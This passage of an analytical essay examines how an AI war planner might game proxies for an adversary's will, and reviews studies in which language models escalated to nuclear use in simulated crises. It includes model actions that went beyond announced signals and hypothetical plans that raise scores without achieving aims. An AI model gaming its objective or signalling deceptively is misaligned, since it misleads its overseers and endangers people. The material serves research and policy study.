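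Analysts also looked for evidence of morale in reports from Spaniards who had lived in the North for years, a decree against "counterrevolutionary crimes" and signs of a large black market. These suggested that morale was falling by early 1968, but not enough to change policy. Morale seems to have fallen further after the bombing stopped, so a planner scored on lowering morale might have rated a bombing halt as the best way to hurt Hanoi.

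In 1966 the JASON group, a panel of scientists who advised the US government, reported that the bombing's effects on Hanoi's will had not appeared "in any tangible way". CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* likewise found no discernible effect on Hanoi's determination. The clearest change in attitude it found was in an ally, South Vietnam, where the bombing had raised confidence.

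### Effects-based operations and their successors

Interest in measurement revived in the 1990s, when cheap computing and the quick victory over Iraq persuaded many officers that they could calculate the results of force. In effects-based operations, a staff starts with the effect it wants and works back to the action that should produce it. Analysts map the enemy as a system of connected parts and predict the effects of breaking a particular part.

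This approach made two kinds of measure standard. A measure of performance records whether forces completed their tasks, and a measure of effectiveness records whether those tasks are achieving the commander's objective. If the objective is to cut a supply route, the number of bombs that hit the bridge measures performance, while the number of lorries still crossing it measures effectiveness.

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, General James Mattis ordered US Joint Forces Command in August 2008 to stop using the concept of effects-based operations. The command shaped training and doctrine for all the services, so his memorandum mattered well beyond its own staff. Mattis argued that the concept required impossible knowledge of the enemy and could not predict how leaders and societies would react. He cited Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, in which Israeli doctrine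 had aimed to give the enemy a "cognitive perception of defeat", largely through precision strikes. He thought reliance on such ideas had contributed to Israel's poor performance.

He did not reject effects-based methods entirely. He wrote that they had proved useful against "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where analysts can measure the results. The bridge in the first section belongs to such a system, unlike the foreign cabinet.

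Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) replied that Mattis was describing a corrupted version, and that the original idea never required perfect intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported airmen's view that the approach would have helped in Iraq in 2003 by making commanders state the outcome they wanted after the fighting. Small Wars Journal noted that the Army War College's journal printed a rebuttal by Tomislav Ruby alongside the memorandum. The defenders are right that a staff should ask what a strike is for, but when the strike is meant to change an adversary's mind, asking doesn't give the staff a way to measure whether it did.

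Measures of effectiveness remained in use after the memorandum. In studies cited by the Army officer Shon McCormick, Joint Forces Command itself called such measures "an important best practice", especially where planners can't predict results. The services still revise their shared guidance, most recently in April 2026, when ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* replaced a 2020 edition. A critic in Small Wars Journal complains that assessment doctrine leaves the choice of indicators to professional judgment and gives staffs little guidance on how to choose what to measure.

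A NATO handbook from CIMIC-COE, the alliance's centre for civil-military cooperation, advises that a measure should relate directly to the commander's aim and start from a baseline. If the measure is hard to write, the staff should reconsider the effect it wants. This advice is sensible for a project to repair wells, but in coercion it would push a staff towards whatever it can count, because the effect the government wants is the hardest to measure.

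### Will to fight

In 2018 RAND published two studies on will to fight for the US Army. In one of them, *National Will to Fight*, McNerney, Connable and colleagues (2018) define it as a government's determination to keep fighting even when success looks less likely or the necessary sacrifices grow. They narrowed 42 possible influences to 15, including the stakes, popular support, allies and casualties, and examined them in historical cases from the First World War to Chechnya.

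They warn that nobody can measure will "with scientific precision", and that a simple measure easily becomes circular, since every government has the will to fight until it stops. They therefore compare opponents by their readiness to make sacrifices, adapt their strategy and take risks. They also found that casualties sometimes strengthened a country's will, as in France in the First World War and the Soviet Union in the Second.

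The sacrifices and risks an adversary accepts are visible, but they may not show how soon it will yield. In late May 1999, a week before the Serbian government yielded, a staff would have seen it still accepting heavy damage and holding out for better terms. A coercer also needs to know whether an adversary will concede a particular demand, which is a narrower question than its will to fight. A government may be ready to fight for years over its capital and still be willing to give up an island.

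RAND's companion study, *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), looks at military units. It found that most military war games leave will out or include only minor proxies for it, and that adding will to simulated battles always changed the outcome, sometimes significantly. These results show that assumptions about will matter, but they don't establish which values are correct. A critic in War on the Rocks objected that RAND's project concentrated on the battlefield and missed how will appears in politics. The national study addresses much of that objection by treating governments as the decision-makers.

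*Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable 2022) presents both models as aids to forecasting as well as description. McNerney and colleagues are more modest, and say that the discussion their questions provoke matters more than any particular answer. An AI planner that converted the answers into a score would leave out that discussion.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

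- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the aim plus some random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. If real effects and errors are normally distributed and vary equally, a plan that scores 20 points above average will deliver, on average, only 10.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the aim in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. A few casualties might make a cabinet more cautious, while thousands make surrender unthinkable.
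- **Causal.** The proxy and the aim go together, but pushing the proxy doesn't move the aim. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims manipulates the proxy. In a story that may be legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that manipulation tends to be the last of these problems to appear as optimization gets stronger. In coercion, it can appear first, because the target has a reason to mislead the coercer as soon as it receives the threat.

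El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. If they are common enough, optimizing the proxy further becomes useless for the real aim (the "weak" law) or harmful to it (the "strong" law). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this into a formal classification that includes benign cases. A designer would therefore want to know how wrong a measure of an adversary's will can be at its worst, but there are far too few past crises to estimate that.

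### Five proxies

Suppose a government wants a neighbour to withdraw its army from a disputed province and keep it out. The government's AI planner could use any of five proxies for the neighbour's willingness to do so, but for each proxy, some plan would raise the score without achieving the aim.

If the planner is scored on damage inflicted, it will target oil depots, because they burn well and the damage shows up clearly on satellite images. The neighbour then stores its fuel in drums instead, as North Vietnam did, and keeps its army where it is.

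If the planner is scored on the tone of the neighbour's public statements, it can raise its score by suspending sanctions for a week whenever a minister talks about peace. Ministers will soon talk about peace every week, whether or not the neighbour's will has weakened. Statements can also overstate a government's resolve, as Milosevic's did after he had accepted NATO's terms.

Troop movements are harder to fake, but the planner can cause real ones by staging a threatening exercise on the neighbour's opposite frontier. The neighbour moves units out of the province to meet the threat, though its government never considered giving the province up, and moves them back when the exercise ends.

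**Analysts' estimates of leaders' beliefs** come closest to what the government cares about, but a planner can distort them. Suppose the analysts rely on intercepted radio traffic, and the planner recommends jamming the most loyal commanders' radios, which looks like an ordinary military measure. Most of the remaining messages come from discouraged units, so the analysts report that resolve is crumbling, even if it has not changed. Political pressure can also distort estimates. The Senate study found that intelligence agencies tended to adjust theirs as pressure grew in Washington for heavier bombing.

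If the planner is scored on signed agreements, it looks for terms that the neighbour will find easy to sign. It offers aid payable on signature, leaves "withdrawal" undefined and schedules the first inspection after the date on which its own performance is scored. The neighbour signs, collects the money and moves its army to the next town. Milosevic's October 1998 promise to reduce his forces would have received full credit under this measure, although it was short-lived.

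### Can coercion be an optimizer's objective?

These failures suggest a general argument against giving coercion to an optimizing planner:

1. An optimizer needs a score by which to rank its options.
2. Nobody can observe an adversary's will, so the score has to be a proxy.
3. Every available proxy separates from will when someone pushes hard on it.
4. Optimizing for coercion therefore defeats the aim.

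Human judgment is probably a better proxy for an adversary's will than a count, but using it doesn't remove the planner's need for a score. Officers can compare plans without counting anything, and engineers can train software to imitate their choices. An experienced officer may recognise that a departing convoy is a routine rotation, which a count of lorries would miss. But the planner would then search for plans that officers like. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of software trained to score a language model's answers, describes how this could go wrong. If good answers tend to be long, the software may learn to reward length, and a system optimized against it will produce longer answers that are no better. *Embedded Agency* argues that a person's judgment also can't be trusted on proposals that have been highly optimized to look good to that person.

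An adversary's will cannot be observed directly, but its effects can provide evidence of it. The second JASON study, in 1967, concluded that the flow of men and supplies to the South reflected Hanoi's intentions more than its capabilities, so the flow was some evidence of will. Doctors also treat pain without observing it, by asking patients and watching how they move. But a target often wants to mislead the coercer, whereas patients usually want their doctor to understand their pain.

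Even a government that cares only whether its neighbour's army leaves and stays away needs an estimate of the neighbour's will. Lasting withdrawal is observable and much harder to fake than a convoy, but it takes months or years to confirm. The planner has to choose its next move this week, so it has to predict whether a withdrawal will last, and that prediction depends on the neighbour's will.

The third premise is too strong, because weak optimization may be safe. Suppose one possible plan in a hundred exploits a flaw in the proxy, and these plans always get the highest scores. A staff that considers five plans chosen at random has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. With a hundred plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with a thousand it is practically certain. A proxy that works tolerably well for a small staff can therefore fail completely for a fast planner, because the planner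 searches more thoroughly. This example assumes that the adversary does not adapt. If the neighbour works out that convoys bring relief, it can fool even a staff that considers only one plan.

Human staffs also use bad proxies, which is an objection to this conclusion. The body count was one, and Mushen and Schroden report that some recent commanders chose metrics to support the story of progress they wanted to tell. If the alternative to an AI planner is a headquarters that inflates its own numbers, the planner might do better, since it has no career to protect. But people can notice that a number no longer measures what it was meant to, while a planner will keep pursuing its score until somebody changes the score. McNamara had approved the attacks on oil depots, and after they failed he recommended no further major escalation of the air war.

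The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. A proxy can diverge from the aim and still leave some benefit, as with the plan that scored 20 and delivered 10. The argument shows that a high score is poor evidence of successful coercion, and that the evidence gets worse as the planner searches harder. It is strong against any planner that pursues one fixed measure of will against an adversary able to learn the measure, but much weaker against software that proposes a few options and leaves people to interpret the target's response.

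### Partial remedies

Designers could use several measures at once. If the planner adds up the scores, it can get a high total by raising whichever is easiest. If only the lowest score counts, the planner has to improve all of them, so a signed agreement doesn't raise the result until the troops have also moved. But one action can distort several measures at once. The exercise on the opposite frontier, for example, might both draw troops out of the province and frighten ministers into sounding conciliatory. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like one, and in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) regards some distortion as unavoidable. Hiding one measure from the planner and using it only to check results would help.

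Designers can also build **uncertainty about what the proxy means** into the objective. Suppose the exercise would remove 90 per cent of the troops for a month, while a smaller demand with a firm assurance would remove 50 per cent, nearly all of them for good. A planner that treats every departure as a withdrawal scores the plans at 90 and 50. One that counts only lasting departures might score them at 0 and 45. A planner that gives each interpretation equal weight scores the exercise at 45 and the smaller demand at 47.5, so it narrowly prefers the smaller demand. It also has a reason to find out which interpretation is right before acting. This works only if the designers have included an interpretation close to the truth, and a target trying to fool the planner will look for a trick that the included interpretations don't cover.

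Another remedy limits how hard the planner optimizes. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, in which the system starts from a set of plans that people trust on average, keeps the top fraction *f* by score, and picks one of those at random. If the score overrates plans in the trusted set by an average of *c* points, it overrates the chosen plan by no more than *c*/*f* on average. In the example above, one plan in a hundred is an exploiting plan. If the score overrates each of these by 200 points and is correct for the rest, *c* is 2. Choosing from the top tenth then gives a 10 per cent chance of an exploiting plan and an average error of 20 points, while choosing from the top hundredth guarantees an exploiting plan and an error of 200.

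The method's weakness is the trusted set. It could be drawn from plans that staffs have drafted in the past, but those include the attacks on North Vietnam's oil. A commander under pressure will also be tempted to make *f* smaller, since the plans appear to improve as it shrinks, up to a point where the improvement suddenly stops. Choosing at random among threats would also be hard to defend to a legislature, or to an ally whose territory is at risk.

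Finally, **people can review what counts as compliance**. This is the most important remedy, because only the government can say whether nine-tenths of a withdrawal satisfies it. But reviewers tend to defer to machines. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. They propose that commanders write out their reasoning for later audit and that colleagues routinely argue against the machine's advice.

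Reviewers would also do better to judge the neighbour's response before they see the planner's score. They should keep to the rule for partial compliance that the staff set beforehand, since by the end everyone involved will have reasons to call a partial withdrawal a success.

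## What language models do in simulated crises

Reviewers would have less to catch if the language model behind a planner leaned towards caution. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models do by having them play national leaders in simulated crises, and most report that the models escalate. They disagree about whether this is because of the models' training, game rules that reward escalation, or assigned objectives that call for it.

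The debate began with two 2024 studies of models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 set actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

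### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the most detailed experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. One power had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal announcing what it would do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The rest ranged from a return to pre-crisis positions, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to nuclear attacks on cities. The program gave every option a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models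 only the descriptions. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Payne also examined 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and found that opponents de-escalated in response 25 per cent of the time. They did so less often after actual nuclear use, 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to an appendix. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times.

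The rules gave nuclear threats little chance to work, so these results are weak evidence that such threats fail against language models. Surrender ended the game, but smaller concessions brought no relief. If one side pulled back while the other kept attacking, the gap between their numbers grew and the side that had pulled back lost territory faster. In the inequality, *q* was no lower than *p*, so even a fully credible threat gave no reason to comply. Warnings also came late. According to the appendix, each model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the opponent had already taken.

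The scoring also favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until either side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted as 350 and a tactical strike as 450, so the strike took more territory. The models did not have access to these numbers, but they could track changes in territory. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) calls the weapons instruments of compellence because they took territory. In Schelling's terms, taking territory this way is closer to brute force, because the opponents lost it without agreeing to give it up.

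### Signals, forecasts and deadlines

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range, which includes the first use of a nuclear weapon, 70 per cent of its actions went beyond what it had announced. On turn 40 of one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened its opponent's cities. Payne interprets this pattern as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. Some of the reasons Claude wrote support that interpretation, though they don't prove what produced its choices.

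GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. It made 241 explicit conditional threats and Claude made 34, and opponents de-escalated after similar shares of them (27 and 29 per cent respectively). In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear power but lost every game against another model. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint, so *p* was low however large *H* was.

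Deadlines reversed the order of the winners. These are the wins and losses in games between different models:

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The other models often forecast well but failed to predict this change. On the 1,000-point scale, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by almost 4 points and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, and GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. An average over hundreds of turns gives the decisive turn no extra weight, so a planner with a good forecasting record can still get that turn wrong.

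The deadlines may not fully explain the reversal. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and rising powers, while some of those with deadlines were more frightening. In these, leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, or that defeat would mean prison or execution. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of its scenario. He also mentions earlier runs in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. Those runs suggest that the deadline itself mattered, but they are not among the 21 games.

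### What the rules contribute

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game stops as soon as either attacks. The best result for an agent is to attack a passive opponent, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack. Staying passive while the other attacks is the worst. Chupilkin ran four models through 320 games, changing one rule at a time:

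| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same as the first, with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, with a known length of ten periods | 100% |

Every version lasted at most ten periods, so announcing the length changed only what the agents knew. Many of their written reasons followed a standard argument from game theory. Nobody can punish an attack made in the last period, so both sides should attack then. This leaves no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last period, so both sides should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

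A compellent objective needs a deadline. If scoring stops on that date, the planner has no incentive to account for what its last move does afterward. Designers can reduce this problem by continuing to score events after the deadline.

War became less common when the agents could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding and an agent could promise restraint and then attack. Nearly all the wars that still occurred began in the first period, before either agent had read anything from the other, so much of the reduction must have come from the prospect of talking or the mention of it in the prompt.

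Payne's tournament also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents produced two of the three full nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in the scenario that rewarded striking first.

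*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Payne's charts count escalations made by the program as the models' own. The objection is fair, because the paper's table shows GPT-5.2 reaching full nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, though Payne's text makes clear that it never chose to. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and they could have raised the totals further, because an opponent that saw only the harsher move may have escalated in response.

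Designers can also build their own theory into a simulation. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported that using nuclear weapons in a regional war would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange. Its evidence came from a tabletop exercise and from simulations with a language model trained on data from that exercise. The simulations were partly meant to substantiate a framework based on the exercise, so their agreement with the framework is weak evidence for it.

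### What the objective contributes

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The analysts expected escalation. In the first case, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players defused the crisis without any demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

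A government could easily give a planner the same instruction. It doesn't limit the demand, tell Red when to stop, or describe the harm a nuclear war would do. A compellent objective should include all three, and a player that isn't given them has to supply them itself.

League and Dawson had only "a few runs" of each case and did not name the model. If they had three runs per case, three without nuclear use would be very unlikely at Payne's rate of 95 per cent, but compatible with any rate up to 63 per cent. Even if all three runs of the second case stayed peaceful and all three of the third turned nuclear, the change of objective might not be the reason. If three of the six runs were going to turn nuclear anyway, chance alone would put all three in the same case one time in ten.

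Their design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and in the first two cases the players had no set goal. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. In the third case, the game turned nuclear even though Red could still write any move it liked, so escalation doesn't seem to require a menu.

The wording of a briefing can have a large effect on how models act, even when the players' goals stay the same. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. With a neutral briefing in English, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory, meaning military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements or threats to leave an alliance. The share was 28.6 per cent when the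 briefing presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9 per cent when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

All eight models became more escalatory under the coercive briefing, but by very different amounts. Kimi K2.6 rose by 0.183 on the study's measure and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.015. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English games as output from a stand-in program rather than real models. The coercive briefing also halved the chance of a peaceful outcome. A staff that describes a crisis to its AI planner in coercive language may therefore get more coercive plans without asking for them.

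Instructions and settings can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When the private thoughts it wrote before acting had to cover ways to de-escalate, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut it by up to 48 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

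These measures are easy to apply, and Elbaum and Panter argue that they make calls to restrict such models premature. Ten runs per setting with one small model are too little evidence for that conclusion. Their game also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A planner could lower its escalation score by giving way, and in Payne's open-ended games GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model because of its restraint.

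### What the model contributes

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) trace models' escalation to the texts they learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials usually voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn to overestimate governments' resolve.

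Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, has described the same imbalance. "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. She added that researchers don't really know why. League and Dawson also saw signs that models were repeating their training data. In their Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board.

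The best evidence that training texts matter comes from changing the language in which a model reasons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and never mentioned civilians or ethics. In one version, the nation was already far ahead and had no need to strike. Given this version in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims.

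But training texts don't explain the differences between models, which presumably learned from much of the same published writing on strategy. Touchent gave nine models the same objective and menu of options. When the strike was unnecessary and the models weren't told which language to reason in, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended it in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 did so every time. Developers' later training probably accounts for some of this gap, as it may have for GPT-4-Base in 2024.

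However, a model's disposition can vary from one test to another. GPT-5.2 recommended every one of those unnecessary strikes, yet it was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games. When it played against itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* compares models on a much larger scale. Its 151 scenarios cover crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per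 cent of answers.

Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the two studies count different things. The benchmark counts single decisions, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The scoring rules and the way each side responded to the other may explain much of the rest.

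The same model often answered the same question differently. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. They also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of the variation between countries may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

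The benchmark also included a test of its menu, in which "None of the above" was added to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics, their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, all 14 alternatives offered conditional cooperation. Coercion depends on conditional offers of this kind, so a menu without them can measure a model's preference for force but not its ability to coerce.

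### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of one model in one scenario, while varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu and whether they set their own goals or receive one. They have tried letting players write their own moves, both with and without a set goal. Payne used a menu in scenarios that told players what they stood to lose. Neither tournament tried the fourth combination, a menu with players who set their own goals.

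The invented figures below show how often nuclear use might occur in each version if a single explanation were correct:

| Source of escalation | Own goals, own moves | Own goals, menu | Set goal, own moves | Set goal, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| The menu | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| The objective and menu together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| The model's disposition | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

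League and Dawson's results fit only the first row, as far as a few runs can show. Real results will probably be a mixture. Repeating all four versions with several models would show how much of the variation comes from the model, because a model with a different disposition might stay near 10 per cent throughout. With 50 games of each version, or 200 per model, researchers would detect a difference between 20 and 50 per cent about nine times in ten.

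Judges would have to rate free-form moves on the same scale as the menu options, without knowing which version a game came from. If another language model did the judging, its own tendencies would affect the results. Human teams should also play some of the games, because League and Dawson note that war games push people towards action too, so some of what looks like a model's bias may be an effect of playing. The human players in Solopova and colleagues' study were students on American university courses, who know less about running a crisis than cabinet ministers do.

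Two further changes would make the experiment more useful to anyone building a planner. First, the rules would make the other side's pressure stop after a concession. If models still never conceded, that would be much stronger evidence of a disposition against conceding than Payne's games provide. Second, some players would receive League and Dawson's instruction to settle the dispute on their own terms, while others would receive a limited demand with a deadline and a stopping rule. The researchers should then count the concessions each side wins as well as the weapons it uses, because a planner that never escalates may also fail to coerce the other side.

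Researchers would need to repeat the work as models change. The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which played the Greenland game, and developers have since released stronger ones. League and Dawson would prefer a locally stored model, so that its developer can't update it during a study. But the most capable models are often available only through their developers' servers, so researchers would still have to check whether a result from the stored model holds for the one a government uses.

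## Threats planned or carried out by machines

A government threatened by a human leader has to judge that leader's character. If it knows that an AI planner makes or carries out the threats, it can instead ask what the planner will do once a threat has failed. The threat may then seem worthless if someone can still call it off, or more frightening if no one can.

### A planner that recalculates

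Suppose a planner works for a government that wants its neighbour to leave an island. The planner threatens an air strike that would punish the neighbour but not recover the island. The neighbour then decides whether to leave, and if it stays, the planner chooses whether to strike.

| Neighbour | Planner | Result for the government | Result for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Has no need to strike | +40 | −30 |
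| Stays | Strikes | −15 | −100 |
| Stays | Drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

At the second step, if the neighbour has stayed, the government loses 15 by striking and nothing by dropping the threat, so a planner that recalculates at every step drops it. The neighbour foresees this and stays, because it would lose 30 by leaving and nothing by staying. If the planner had been unable to reconsider, the neighbour would have left to avoid losing 100, and the government would have gained 40 without striking.

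Human leaders have the same problem, but a neighbour can't be sure that an angry president will calculate so coolly. It could be more certain how software would act, especially if it has stolen a copy or bought the same commercial model and can simulate the crisis hundreds of times. It would still have some doubt, because language models are inconsistent.

Designers could make the planner count later crises too. If the government would lose 20 in future disputes by dropping the threat, striking at a loss of 15 becomes the better choice and the threat is credible again. But scholars disagree about how much backing down harms a reputation, so the 20 would be a guess, and the planner might bomb the neighbour because of it.

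The government could instead bind the planner to strike if the neighbour refuses to leave. It then gains 40 if the neighbour leaves and loses 15 if the neighbour stays, so binding is worthwhile as long as the chance of refusal is below 40 ÷ (40 + 15), or 73 per cent. If the threat is nuclear and the government would lose 1,000 from retaliation, the limit falls to 40 ÷ (40 + 1,000), just under 4 per cent. The same formula applies to brinkmanship. The limit applies to the total chance of a strike, including one that happens because the neighbour misunderstands the demand or a sensor falsely reports a refusal.

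### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came close to building such a binding threat. Its Perimeter system, which Westerners often call Dead Hand, was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack even if the attack had killed the leadership. The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and described how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). According to Blair, the general staff would activate Perimeter in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. If the station's equipment then detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the general staff, it would form a launch order and transmit it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to missiles that could fire without their local crews.

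On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union launched a communications rocket from a test site, and 40 minutes later a long-range missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked the test but at first saw nothing unusual in it.

Accounts differ on how much the Soviet Perimeter system relied on people. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that Perimeter passed the ability to launch to a junior official in a bunker. If that official could refuse, the Soviet commitment to retaliate was weaker than "automatic" suggests.

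Perimeter was also secret, and a threat can't deter an adversary that hasn't heard of it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter went into service, did not know about it. Blair wrote about the system in the *New York Times* in 1993, but news of it spread slowly. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described an article by Thompson as the system's "public unveiling".

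Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. First, Soviet officials hid most things, even from their own arms negotiators. Second, the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick a system they knew about. Third, Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Leaders who had perhaps ten minutes to respond to a radar warning, and who feared losing their chance to retaliate, might have launched because of a false alarm such as a flock of geese. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was real.

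On that account, Perimeter lowered *q*, the chance that the United States would suffer a nuclear attack even if it did nothing. It could do this in secret because it worked by reassuring leaders in Moscow. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the chance that Perimeter would fail. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when the general staff would have switched the system on.

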